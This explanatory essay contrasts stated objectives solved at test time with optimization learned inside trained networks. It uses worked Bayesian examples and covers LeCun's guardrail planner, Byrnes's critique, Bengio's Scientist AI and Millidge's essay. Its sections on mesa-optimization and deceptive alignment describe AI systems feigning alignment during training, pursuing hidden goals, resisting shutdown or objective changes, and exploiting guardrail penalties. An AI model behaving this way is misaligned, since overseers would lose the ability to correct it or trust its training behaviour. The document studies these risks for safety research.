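# Explicit Test-Time Optimization of a Stated Objective and Learned Internal Optimization

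## Stated objectives, solvers and learned computation

In explicit test-time optimization, a system's designers write down a criterion for a good answer, and a known procedure searches for an answer that satisfies it for each new input. Route planners that minimize travel time work this way, as do statistics programs that fit a curve by least squares. Learned internal optimization may arise when a neural network is trained. Training adjusts the network's parameters (often billions of numbers) until its outputs score well, and the resulting computation may itself include a search towards a target that nobody wrote down. AI safety researchers disagree about which of the two is a better basis for powerful systems. Their arguments draw on optimization theory and Bayesian statistics as much as on machine learning, and these fields use some of the same words for different things.

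### Training and test time

Training a modern AI system usually means running an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the system's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the system did on example data. Test time is when someone runs the trained system on a new input, normally with its parameters fixed. The name comes from the practice of holding back some data to test a model, but the term also covers everyday use.

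An objective can be used during training or at test time. The training loss determines which parameters the system ends up with, and is usually not used after that. For example, a language model that learned by predicting the next word does not compute its prediction error while answering a user, since there is no correct next word to compare against. A stated objective, in contrast, is a criterion that the designers wrote down and that some procedure, called the solver, should minimize, maximize or sample from at test time. Parts of the stated objective may come from training.

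### One small problem and several solvers

One example can illustrate all the main kinds of solver. Suppose a room is usually at 20 degrees, and let θ be today's unknown deviation from that temperature. The prior, the distribution describing what we believe about θ before measuring, is N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A thermometer whose errors also have variance 1 reads two degrees above usual, so the measurement is x = 2. The problem is to infer θ from x.

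By Bayes' rule, the probability of a value of θ given the reading is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting that reading if the value were true. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and without its constants the sum is

E(θ) = θ²/2 + (2 − θ)²/2.

This objective is an energy, a number assigned to each candidate answer that is lower for better or more probable answers. The purpose of each term can be read from the objective. The first term grows as θ moves away from the usual temperature, and the second grows as θ moves away from the reading. The energy is 2 at θ = 0 and θ = 2, and reaches its minimum of 1 at θ = 1. Because the prior and the thermometer are equally reliable, the best single answer is halfway between the usual temperature and the reading.

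Gradient descent finds the minimum by stepping downhill. The slope of the energy is 2θ − 2, and each step subtracts the slope times the step size from the current guess. With a step size of 0.25 and a first guess of 0, the next guesses are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the energy falls from 2 to 1.25, 1.06 and 1.02. Each step halves the distance to the minimum at θ = 1. Neural networks train by the same method, with the parameters in place of θ and the loss in place of the energy, which is one reason people discussing "optimization" in AI so easily switch between the two phases.

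With the numbers filled in, the update simplifies to θ ← 0.5θ + 0.5, which halves the guess and adds a half. Fixed-point iteration means applying a map like this repeatedly until its output equals its input, which here happens at θ = 1. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) explains that any fixed-point problem can be restated as minimizing the squared gap between the map's output and its input. A smooth minimization can also be restated as a search for a point where the slope is zero. However, a person given only the instruction to halve the guess and add a half would reach 1 without learning that there was an energy or why 1 is a good answer.

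A single best value also doesn't show how certain the estimate is. The posterior, the probability distribution over the unknown given the data, does. It is proportional to exp(−E(θ)), and in this example it is N(1, 1/2), centred on 1 with half the variance of the prior. Few real problems have such a simple formula, because normalizing the posterior requires the evidence p(x), the overall probability of the data, which is a sum or integral over every possible value of the unknowns. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of sorting n data points into K clusters with unknown centres, where the computation needed to calculate the evidence directly grows like K to the power n.

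Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the evidence by using a random walk whose long-run visits follow a chosen distribution. In the simplest form of the popular Metropolis-Hastings version, each round proposes a random move, with steps up and down equally likely. The walk always takes a move that lowers the energy, and takes one that raises it with probability exp(−increase). Going from θ = 1 to θ = 2 raises the energy by 1, so that move is accepted about 37% of the time. These occasional uphill moves keep the walk from settling at 1. Over a long run it visits values in the proportions of N(1, 1/2), with about two thirds of its visits between 0.3 and 1.7. The starting point stops mattering under fairly general conditions, which *A pedestrian's approach to Bayesian methods for inverse problems* (2026) sets out. The user has to choose the size of the proposed moves, which affects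 how often they are accepted. The same introduction cites an optimal acceptance rate of 44% for one unknown and around 23% for several.

Variational inference turns the task back into optimization. One picks a family of manageable distributions q and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The divergence itself contains the awkward evidence, but Blei and colleagues derive an identity that moves it out of the way:

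log p(x) = KL(q ‖ posterior) + ELBO(q).

The last term, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), is the average under q of log p(θ, x) − log q(θ), which one can compute or estimate. The left side does not depend on q, so for a fixed model, raising the ELBO reduces the divergence by the same amount. In the thermometer problem, log p(x) is about −2.27. Using the prior N(0, 1) as q gives an ELBO of −3.42. Shifting q's mean to the posterior mean, which makes q N(1, 1), raises the ELBO to −2.42. Also reducing the variance, which makes q N(1, 1/2), raises it to its maximum, −2.27, because q is then the posterior.

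In practice, people choose between MCMC and variational inference by how much computation each needs. Blei and colleagues note that MCMC tends to need more but is guaranteed to produce exact samples in the limit, whereas variational inference is usually faster but can only find the closest distribution in its chosen family, which generally understates the variance.

### Amortized inference

All of these solvers must start over for each new thermometer reading. Amortized inference does most of the computation once, by training a network to output in one pass the answer a solver would compute. For the thermometer, one would draw many values of θ from the prior, add simulated noise to get a reading for each, and train the network on the pairs. The exact posterior for a reading x is N(x/2, 1/2), so the network must learn to halve its input and output a constant variance. After training, it maps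 a reading of 2 to a mean of 1 without evaluating the energy.

Amos distinguishes fully amortized models, which map a problem to its solution without access to the objective, from semi-amortized ones, which use the objective as they run, typically over several iterations. In his example with a model of handwritten digits, a network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while a conventional solver took about 8 seconds to reach the same quality. He puts the speed-up at 25,000 times. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, illustrate the same shift of computation from use to training with the language model BLOOM, which took over a million GPU-hours to train and afterwards generates text on a single GPU.

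The network has no guarantee of accuracy away from its training data. Simulated thermometer readings have mean 0 and variance 2, so about 95% of them fall between −2.8 and 2.8. Training does not determine the network's output for a reading of 10, where the correct centre is 5. Gradient descent on the energy, with the reading changed from 2 to 10, still reaches 5.

Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, ran almost exactly this problem in ten dimensions, with the same prior and noise variance in each. When all ten readings were close to 2, their standard network failed completely, and its reported variance collapsed to zero, though the correct variance is 1/2. A single reading of 2 is ordinary, but only about 3% of data sets simulated from this model lie as far from the centre as ten such readings, and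 the network was trained on only 1,024 simulations. Adding a training term that penalized violations of Bayes' rule on unlabelled observations brought the answers back close to the exact posterior, so the failure came from this way of training and need not occur in every amortized network.

The decline can also be gradual. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) tested a two-dimensional version. The network recovered the exact answer very well on data like its training data, and its error generally grew as the test data departed further from them. But a network that compressed each data set to two numbers, the fewest that suffice for the task, lost little accuracy when the noise changed. Schmitt and colleagues warn of "silent errors", because a wrong posterior from such a network can look perfectly legitimate.

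### Three questions that often run together

Calling a system "an optimizer with an objective" can imply several different claims, including claims about where its criterion and its procedure came from. A person may have specified either one, or it may have come out of training. The two origins vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Written procedure | Learned procedure |
|---|---|---|
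| **Written criterion** | Gradient descent on the thermometer energy | A trained network that looks at the slope of that energy and outputs the next guess |
| **Learned criterion** | A hand-coded planner that picks the action which a trained reward predictor scores highest | A human being, whose motives and ways of planning both came out of evolution |

Pure explicit test-time optimization is in the top left cell, and learned internal optimization is in the bottom right. Learned update rules, which have their own literature, are in the top right. Amos describes one that took about four thousand processor-months to train and then outperformed many standard methods at training other models. He also reports that researchers who analyzed learned optimizers found familiar techniques in them, such as momentum (carrying over part of the previous step). The fully amortized thermometer network also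 belongs in the top right cell, although its written criterion was used only to train it, not when it runs.

The bottom left cell is common in robotics and control. A planner there often also requires a world model, which is a learned predictor of what follows from a state and an action. So an objective that someone wrote down can still depend on a good deal of training.

No cell of the table guarantees that the procedure reaches the criterion's optimum or, for a sampler, its distribution. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.25, gradient descent on the thermometer energy jumps between 0 and 2 forever. With a step size of 1.5, the guesses go 3, −3, 9 and continue to diverge. The criterion and procedure are both written and simple, but the answer is useless. If a variational method allows only distributions with variance 1, its solver can find the best of them, N(1, 1), and still be 0.15 short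 of the best possible ELBO. This shortfall is called the approximation gap. It is distinct from the amortization gap, which is the further loss when a network outputs a distribution worse than the best one allowed.

MCMC comes closer to a guarantee. According to *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger et al., 2026), if a sampler mixes and converges, it returns the posterior of the assumed model by construction. An amortized network given data unlike its training simulations can instead produce an output that does not match any coherent Bayesian update for the model. The MCMC guarantee still depends on convergence, since a chain that has not run long enough can miss whole regions of a complicated posterior.

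*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained model almost surely fails to fully satisfy its training objective, however well people specified it, partly because limited computing power leaves some optimization error and partly because engineers often stop training early on purpose.

Reaching the optimum also doesn't prove that the criterion was right. If the thermometer hangs in the sun and reads three degrees too high, a flawless solver will still return N(1, 1/2), the exact posterior of a bad model.

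### Mesa-optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for the bottom right cell of the table. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent fits this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well because a designer optimized it, but it does no search itself, so it is not an optimizer.

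Training a network involves one optimizer by definition, the learning algorithm. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. Mesa-optimization occurs when the base optimizer finds a model that is itself an optimizer. That model is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select among its own outputs is its mesa-objective. The paper glosses "mesa" as Greek for "below", the counterpart of "meta". The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network running an optimization algorithm, not to a separate agent inside it.

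Under this definition, identifying a mesa-optimizer requires examining a network's internal computation as well as its outputs. A thermometer network that simply halves its input is not an optimizer. Another network might start from θ = 0 and internally repeat the update θ ← 0.5θ + 0.25x a dozen times, which is gradient descent on the energy for any reading x. The two networks would give nearly the same answers, but only the second performs a search.

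*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training can produce a model that searches because, when inputs vary widely, searching for a good answer can work better than memorizing one for every situation. It adds that this can happen whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including on next-word prediction. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy calculation in which the base optimizer has P bits of optimization available. It uses f(s) bits to build a model that can do s bits of search on its own, and the rest to tune the model for N different kinds of situation. Each situation then benefits from (P − f(s))/N + s bits in total. As N grows, each situation gets less tuning but still gets all s bits of the model's own search, so a varied environment favours search. They say that the calculation rests on many questionable simplifications, and it doesn't estimate how likely training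 is to produce search.

Safety researchers worry about this for two reasons. A system might optimize powerfully when its designers never intended it to, and take extreme actions as a result. It might also optimize for the wrong target. The base optimizer selects models only by their outputs on training data, so it can select a model with any mesa-objective that leads to good outputs on those data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Reaching the door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate competently to the red objects instead of the door. They call the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the designers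 want.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate how far a learned objective can differ from the objective used to select the system that learned it. Evolution selected human beings for passing on their genes, but people pursue food, company and other things that used to go along with that, and sometimes decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues call this an evocative analogy that will not bear intense scrutiny, which seems fair. It shows that the objectives can differ, but it provides little evidence about how often gradient descent will cause this.

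The most troubling case is deceptive alignment. A model that has its own target and represents the fact that it is in training could behave as its trainers wish so that training leaves the target alone. Good behaviour in training would then be no evidence about behaviour afterwards. This worry does not arise in the same form with a written objective, because people can read the criterion, even if it has other flaws. They have to infer a learned target from behaviour that many different targets would explain equally well, or from internals that are hard to interpret. Hubinger and colleagues argued this from theory in 2019. They judged that the systems of the day produced no dangerous mesa-optimizers, and conceded that without a precise general definition of "optimizer" it would be hard to establish whether a given model was one.

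### Three positions

People who accept these definitions still disagree about safety. One position, associated with what Yann LeCun calls objective-driven AI, is that a stated objective makes a system safe by construction, because the solver selects only plans that do well on criteria people wrote. These criteria include guardrail objectives, which are terms added to the task objective to rule out unsafe plans. A second position, held by some who contrast "direct" with "amortized" optimization, is that hard search on a fixed objective is the greater danger, because it makes over-optimization likely. Over-optimization means pushing an imperfect objective so far that its score improves while the true outcome gets worse. A third position is that no clean line separates the two kinds, because stated objectives contain learned parts and trained networks can contain solvers, sometimes by design,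 as in MesaNet, a 2026 sequence model built around "locally optimal test-time training".

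## The case that a stated objective makes a system safe

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, wants AI systems to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Companies rely on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, to make language models behave well. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he objects that a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) after another without planning its answer. If each token has a probability e of making the answer incorrect, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 1% and n = 200, that is about 13%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, so it doesn't describe models that check and correct their own work. But the case for objective-driven AI doesn't depend on this calculation.

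### How an objective-driven system plans

LeCun's design gives separate jobs to separate modules. Perception turns sensor data into a representation of the current state, s₀. The world model W predicts the next state from a state and an action. Cost modules assign numbers to the predicted states, and a module called the actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest total. The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. Guardrail costs apply to every state along the way, and LeCun describes them as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". For a plan of k actions, the system chooses a₀, …, aₖ₋₁ to minimize

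C_task(sₖ) + C_guard(s₁) + … + C_guard(sₖ), where sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ).

LeCun calls this identical to model predictive control, an established engineering method in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The solver can be gradient descent, graph search or another standard method.

Suppose a warehouse cart is 8 metres from a loading bay. Its task cost is the predicted distance in metres from the bay at the end of the plan. Its guardrail cost is 5 for each predicted state within a metre of a person, and 0 otherwise. The solver compares three plans.

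| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight, passing a worker | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Go around the shelves | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The cart takes the first step of the route around the shelves. Its cameras then supply a new s₀, and the cycle starts again. If the worker has left, the straight route no longer has a guardrail cost, and the cart may switch to it.

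For longer tasks, LeCun proposes several levels of planning. His example is a trip from New York University to Paris. A high-level plan to reduce the distance to Paris produces the subtask of getting to the airport. That subtask becomes the objective for a lower level, which plans how to leave the building and find a taxi. Each level has its own guardrail costs.

### Three claims in "safe by construction"

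LeCun concludes that guardrail objectives can make such systems "safe by construction". That phrase combines claims about reading the objective, what determines the output, and the effect of more computation, each of which could be true without the others.

People can read the objective and replace it. A warehouse engineer can find the number 5, change it to 50 and see the effect in the next plan, without retraining. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post about the design, argues that explicit planning also makes a system much easier to inspect, because people can check the predicted states for catastrophes before the system acts. To do this, they must understand the world model's internal states, which the post considers feasible. One commenter was doubtful because the world model is still a mass of learned numbers, and a cost computed from them may not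 measure what people think it does.

A trained network called the configurator complicates the safety case because it adjusts the other modules, including the cost, for each task. LeCun suggests limiting it to something simple, such as setting the weights on a few hard-wired terms. But if the configurator lowered the warehouse penalty from 5 to 1, the cart would drive past the worker, even though every term in the objective would still be readable.

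The output also depends on the objective. The cart goes around the shelves because that plan has the lowest total cost, and different costs would have led to a different choice. This is only true while the solver makes the choice. The design has an optional policy network that learns to imitate the planner's decisions so that the cart can act faster, which is amortized inference applied to actions. A cart that runs on the policy network alone never computes a guardrail cost.

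Finally, extra computation serves only the stated objective. If the cart compares 3,000 routes, including the original three, the lowest total can only stay the same or fall. The solver has no separate target, whereas extra computation in a mesa-optimizer might serve a target nobody wrote down. However, the stated objective determines only what the system ultimately minimizes, not how. A longer search might find that the cart can reach a total of 0 by blocking the aisle with a pallet to keep workers out, then driving straight to the bay, even though nobody asked for a blocked aisle.

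### Penalties and constraints

The cart's guardrail is a penalty, so the solver can trade it against the task. Suppose fallen boxes lengthen the route around the shelves, and it now ends 6 metres short of the bay. Its total is 6 and the straight route's is still 5, so the cart drives past the worker, even though the guardrail is unchanged and the solver has worked perfectly. With a penalty of w, one violation lowers the total whenever it reduces the task term by more than w.

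A hard constraint prevents this trade. The solver minimizes the task cost only among plans that keep every predicted state more than a metre from any person. The cart then takes the long route at a cost of 6, however low the task cost of the straight route.

A large enough penalty can have the same effect when the possible gain is limited. As long as waiting is safe, the cart always has a plan that costs 8, so any penalty above 8 rules out the straight route. For an open-ended task, such as making money, the designers may not know of any limit on the gain. A hard constraint avoids this problem, but sometimes no plan satisfies it. If a worker walks up to the cart, even waiting breaks the rule, so the designers must specify in advance what happens then.

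Uncertainty weakens a penalty further. LeCun's slides allow planning on either the average or the worst predicted outcome. If the worker has a 1 in 20 chance of being near the straight route, planning on the average gives that route an expected penalty of only 0.25, so the planner prefers it to a detour with a cost of 2. Planning on the worst case applies the full penalty of 5. A hard constraint requires a similar choice, because forbidding every conceivable violation might stop the cart from ever moving, while limiting the probability of a violation permits some. Both kinds of guardrail apply to predicted states, so a planner can exploit errors in the predictions.

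LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, whose website describes systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan actions to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". In optimization, "subject to" normally introduces a constraint, whereas the 2024 slides add guardrail costs to the objective. One sentence on a website isn't a specification, but the difference would matter in a real system.

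LeCun also made the general case for planning in a conversation with James Manyika of Google, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He says that with a world model, one can specify a target state and use optimization to find the interventions that lead to it. By contrast, he says, pure language models do no search, and generating many answers and rating them is a very primitive form of search. He expects people to keep directing AI systems that outperform them at research, saying "we will still be their boss". The conversation doesn't cover how guardrails would work.

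### Byrnes's objection to the cost module

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the position paper behind the lecture, describes a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that plays the role of pain or hunger in an animal. It proposes that some terms of this cost make the system behave well towards people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that LeCun has left this most important part of the cost module unspecified. He finds only a few sentence fragments on how to write those terms.

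Byrnes begins with the terms the paper does name, which include hunger, pain and curiosity. A system that minimizes these terms has an incentive to gain resources, avoid being switched off and stop people from changing its objective, since all of these help keep the terms low in the future. Removing the three terms wouldn't solve the problem, because a system whose objective is to design a better solar cell has the same incentives. Byrnes also thinks curiosity may be necessary for the system to work at all. So the third claim in "safe by construction" can be exactly true and still give little assurance that the system is safe.

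The terms for kindness are harder, and the paper gives no procedure for producing them, so Byrnes tries to supply one. People would watch videos of the robot and score each frame for how well it treats others. A network would learn to predict the scores, and engineers would then freeze it and put it in the cost module. He sees two ways this could fail. The frozen network might give an excellent score to a situation unlike anything in its training data, such as people strapped to beds on heroin drips who keep thanking the machine. The critic, a network that estimates future costs, might also rate a strange plan far too highly, and the planner searches for plans with unusually good ratings. Byrnes doesn't claim that the heroin scenario would happen, but he sees no strong reason to expect that nothing like it would.

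A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module would probably read the world model's internal variables, not raw video. Byrnes replied that he had thought of this but left it out because he wasn't sure. He also asked how an immutable module could read variables that keep changing as the world model learns. In the warehouse example, the guardrail formula might stay the same while further training changed what the variable for "distance to a person" represents.

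Byrnes's main concern is that the planner, the world model and the critic will each perform the function it is named for, and that the system will carry out a harmful plan as a result. He is less worried about a hidden optimizer. He considers a planning agent concealed in the world model unlikely in this kind of system, and thinks designers could guard against it. He would therefore accept much of the contrast with learned internal optimization but still reject the conclusion that the system is safe.

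LeCun responds to the specification problem by saying that people already design objectives for human and superhuman entities, which he calls "law making." He expects to get AI objectives right through trial and error and tests in sandboxed systems. The analogy is fair for companies, which respond to rules and penalties. But laws mostly govern people who already have some concern for others. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write that concern into a cost module, though he guesses that the equivalent in the human brain would fit into hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode.

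I think this leaves LeCun's argument strongest where people can state the harm directly.

A rule about keeping carts away from workers is easy to write and test, and AMI Labs lists industrial process control and robotics among its intended applications. The argument is much weaker for a general assistant, whose guardrails would have to cover harms that nobody has thought of.

### Built-in search and the pressure to learn search

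Another argument for stated objectives is that a built-in solver might make training less likely to produce a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that designers could hard-code the search and have the network supply only the objective. The more optimization the hard-coded search does, the less the network needs to do internally. They noted that the best systems for Go, chess and shogi already combined hard-coded tree search with learned heuristics. Whether chess networks in such systems still learn to look ahead is an empirical question.

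Their toy calculation doesn't support the suggestion without a further assumption. If built-in search contributes h bits, each situation benefits from (P − f(s))/N + s + h bits in total. Because h is constant, it doesn't change the value of s that maximizes the total. The suggestion works if optimization has diminishing returns. For example, if 20 bits are enough for near-perfect performance and the built-in search provides 15, training gains little from a network that does more than 5 bits of search itself.

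A reader of the forum version asked how this would help, since the danger comes from a misaligned objective and the network would still learn the objective. The reply was that hard-coded search might prevent mesa-optimization altogether, and wasn't meant to make the learned objective any better aligned. Another participant argued that hard-coding the search helps even if the objective is learned, because programmers then know which part of the system contains the objective and can train it directly towards a chosen goal or restrict its form. If the network learns both the search and the objective, they first have to work out which of its weights represent the objective. The same participant acknowledged that the learned objective could still be very wrong in situations unlike the training data.

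This advantage is real but limited. It moves a system from the bottom right cell of the earlier table to the bottom left, where the criterion is learned but people know where it is. It also depends on the learned parts doing only their intended jobs, and commenters on the post about LeCun's design disagreed about whether they would. One argued that if a system is already an optimizer, training is under little pressure to create another. Another replied that every module has its own job and might do it better by optimizing. For example, a world model that predicts people has to predict how they plan, and Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a network able to reason about optimization could reuse the same machinery to optimize. A third commenter was moderately optimistic that designers could tailor a world model narrowly enough that it would remain only a world model.

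*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* objects to this kind of reassurance. The arguments in "Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrated how mesa-optimizers could arise, so showing that one of those arguments doesn't apply doesn't show that mesa-optimizers won't arise. A safety case needs a positive argument that training will not produce a misaligned optimizer, and a weaker incentive to produce one is not enough.

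### Scientist AI and a fixed inference target

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors tried to supply such an argument for a different kind of system, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They don't expect adding a safety goal to a task goal to work, because the two are likely to conflict and the system can then look for loopholes in the safety goal. Scientist AI has no task goal. It estimates how probable statements are, and its target is the Bayesian posterior.

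The design combines a world model, which generates theories about the causes of the observed data, with an inference machine, which uses them to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. Bayes' rule sets each theory's weight, and the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, which favours simple theories. The system then averages the predictions of all the theories by weight. If two theories have equal weight, and an action has no chance of causing harm under one and a 20% chance under the other, the correct answer is 10%, but a system that used only the first theory would report no risk.

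Bengio and his co-authors propose amortized inference, in which a trained network answers questions without solving each one from scratch. It would use methods such as generative flow networks, which learn to generate objects with probability proportional to a given score. They consider MCMC too slow and inaccurate for this purpose, partly because a random walk has trouble moving between separate regions of high probability. The network can do extra computation at test time by generating explanations that refine its estimates. Scientist AI therefore has a written criterion but a largely learned procedure, and the worry about what training puts inside a network applies to it.

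The claim about extra computation is more persuasive here than for a planner. The training loss reaches its minimum only when the network's probabilities match a known mathematical target, so more training should bring them closer to it. In the thermometer problem, a better solver gets closer to N(1, 1/2) and cannot improve beyond it, whereas a planner with more computation may keep finding stranger plans with lower costs. But the posterior is only as good as the prior and the data, as in the example of the thermometer hanging in the sun.

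The answers also have to be about whether a statement is true, not only about what people would write about it. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, plans to label its training data for this purpose. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the data will record that someone made the claim, and the system will have to infer whether it is true. Bengio summed up the approach on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization: "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety."

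### Hidden agency in the inference network

A network trained to match a posterior could still contain an optimizer with its own target. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives several reasons not to expect one:

- Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the network for its effects on the world.
- Each consistent question has one correct probability, which leaves a hidden agent no choice between equally good answers. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible, for which the probability is undefined, so the system should reject such questions.
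- The network keeps no memory between questions in which to store a plan.
- A theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits. Ten of them reduce its prior probability by a factor of 1,024.

The last reason applies to the theories the system considers, not to the network that does the inference. A network with a hidden target can still evaluate a short, honest theory. For the network itself, the proposal's argument is that computing power is always scarce, so using some of it on a secret plan would make predictions worse somewhere else. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much worse they would be, or whether training would detect the difference. The argument from unique answers has a similar gap, because it holds at the exact minimum of the training loss, which Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge a real network will not reach.

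In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the period before that minimum. They require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it depends only on the fixed data and the prior. For instance, nobody may choose between versions of the network based on what happened after deployment. When the system is in use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if its probability of still causing a specified harm exceeds a set threshold. The analysis covers harms that require either many coordinated underestimates of risk or very large ones, but not harms that a single ordinary mistake could cause.

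They then group predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove that, at any step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is a limit on how much training can multiply that fraction within a band. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the fraction by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

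Training favours accurate predictors over random ones by an enormous factor, but the bound compares predictors within a band, where all are equally accurate. The argument depends on training not favouring the dangerous predictors within a band. Bengio and colleagues argue that there is no reason it would, because no training signal depends on consequences. Hubinger and colleagues' worry suggests a possible reason. If internal search helps a network predict well, training may favour networks that search, and some of those may search for the wrong thing. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it reduces the disagreement to the size of C, which nobody has measured for a system of this kind.

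Bengio and colleagues accept that an inner optimizer could exist in the network's weights, give coherent explanations in general and distort only the answers that matter for safety. They reply that it would either reveal its aims in explanations that people can audit or have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, and they argue that such patterns are rare at every level of loss. They concede that some of what a network represents internally may be impossible to express in words, and that they have not fully solved how to get a model to report everything it knows. LawZero presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

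Even an honest predictor could become part of a dangerous system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that someone could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and then carry out the answers. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects more broadly that the proposal neglects the consequences of its own success and would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI. Bengio and his co-authors would use the predictor as a guardrail against being turned into an agent. It would estimate the probability that an action violates any plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if the probability exceeded a threshold. Because this is a constraint rather than a penalty, a larger gain on the task could not offset a probability above the threshold. The guardrail also partly answers Byrnes, because the designers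 would not have to settle on one exact definition of harm, although they would still have to supply a rule.

LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working product. It plans to do so in 2027, starting with a guardrail that evaluates the actions of other companies' AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

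## The case that strong search on a fixed objective is dangerous

LeCun wants a solver to search hard for plans that do well on a stated objective. Two AI safety researchers have raised concerns about hard search that apply even if the solver works correctly. In 2022 Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that systems built this way, which he calls direct optimizers, are probably more dangerous than amortized optimizers. A direct optimizer computes each answer by running a new optimization, while an amortized optimizer learns a map from problems to solutions and afterwards only applies it. Paul Christiano had raised a different worry in 2016, that if the candidates are programs, the best one may turn out to be an optimizer with aims of its own.

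### Direct and amortized optimization

Millidge takes the distinction from variational inference. Let q be a distribution over the unknown θ with adjustable settings λ, such as a mean and a variance. Direct optimization finds the best settings for one data point x:

λ*(x) = argmin over λ of KL(q(θ; λ) ‖ p(θ | x)).

"Argmin" means the value that makes the quantity smallest. Amortized optimization starts from a dataset D of data points paired with their solutions, and adjusts the parameters φ of a function f until its outputs match the solutions:

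φ* = argmin over φ of the average over D of L(λ*, f(x; φ)),

where L is a loss that measures the mismatch. For the thermometer, f(x; φ) could simply be φx, and training would find φ = 1/2.

The version of Millidge's essay on his website has "argmax" in both formulas, which would select the worst answer. The forum copy correctly has argmin. If q already has the correct variance of 1/2, its divergence from the thermometer posterior is (m − 1)² for a mean of m. Minimizing this gives m = 1, whereas maximizing it would send m to infinity. Millidge also writes the joint probability p(x, θ) where the formula above has the posterior. This changes the quantity only by log p(x), which doesn't depend on λ, so the minimum stays in the same place.

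Millidge's safety argument is mostly about agents that choose actions. For an agent, as one commenter suggested, direct optimization means choosing the action with the lowest loss in the current situation. His main example is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore possible sequences of moves. The program builds the tree of moves during a single decision and can make it as deep as time allows.

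### What more computing power does

A planner with ten options at every step has 1,000 plans to choose from when it looks three steps ahead, and a trillion when it looks twelve steps ahead. Some of the added plans may be unlike anything the system has done before, and if one of them scores best, the planner switches to it. This is why Millidge thinks a direct optimizer's behaviour can diverge without limit from its past behaviour. The warehouse cart might go around the shelves a thousand times, then start blocking the aisle with a pallet once a faster processor lets it search further ahead.

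A cart trained to imitate a thousand drives by human operators would instead use extra computing power to reproduce the distribution of those drives more accurately. In the limit, Millidge says, an amortized optimizer like this converges on the Bayesian posterior over solutions given its data. If that posterior gives little probability to unsafe behaviour, more computation and better algorithms should make the system safer. The main remaining risk is misgeneralization, in which the network gives dangerous behaviour more probability than the true posterior does.

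He adds that amortized systems are less likely to make sudden jumps in ability. A chess program that uses tree search needs only the rules and a great deal of computation to play at any level, but an amortized player must train on millions of games. He also expects amortized systems to follow the power laws that researchers have found in generative models, where each further improvement takes much more computation than the last.

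The same reasoning limits what such a system can be used for. Some people have suggested asking a very capable language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. Millidge replies that this can't work even in theory, because no such textbook is in the training data. A more accurate model would produce something closer to what people today would write if they speculated about one.

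The two kinds of system also require different safety work. Millidge thinks that with a direct optimizer of unlimited power, designers control only the reward function, so safety depends on getting it right. With an amortized system, they also control the dataset and might be able to teach the system a "general fuzzy notion" of human values.

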